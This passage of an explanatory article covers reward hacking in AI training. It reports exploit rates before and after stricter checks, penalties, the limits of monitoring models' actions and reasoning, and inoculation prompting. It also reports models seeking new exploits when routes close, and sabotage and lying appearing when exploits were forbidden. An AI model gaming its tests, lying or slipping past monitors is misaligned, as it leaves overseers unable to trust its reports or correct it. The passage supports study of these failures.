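Thaman tried making checks stricter, protecting files and reducing the model's access to information it didn't need. Together these measures lowered the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely fell, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The initial 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the paper's 13 standard rates, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. Thaman expects such measures to become less effective as models find subtler exploits. Rogero also reports that models often look for another route when developers close one.

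Repairing training tasks takes time. According to ITmedia, Anthropic discarded three days of training in February 2026 after seeing signs of exploitation, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it reviewed them.

### Penalties and permission

Developers can also subtract points when they detect an exploit. Rogero cites work by the Qwen team, which found that penalizing particular patterns reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. An undetected exploit still earns the full reward. Monitoring a model's actions and written reasoning can catch many exploits, but it misses some and is not reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

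A stranger remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that exploits are allowed. In an October 2025 experiment summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained a model on examples of exploited tests, with prompts that asked for the exploits. The model did not learn to exploit tests in general.

The November 2025 study used the same idea to limit the spread from exploits to other misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's title, strictly forbidding exploits made sabotage and lying more likely. One possible explanation is that rewarding a model for an exploit its instructions forbid also rewards disobedience. Allowing the exploit would avoid this, because the model would be rewarded for doing as it was asked.

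Rogero writes that giving the model permission to exploit the tests worked better than training on human feedback, but that researchers don't understand well why. One gap, found in 2026, is that common remedies can hide misbehaviour that returns in particular contexts. Anthropic's researchers recommend using permission only alongside other measures. It also doesn't correct the exploited tests, so developers still have to repair them if they want the model to learn the task.
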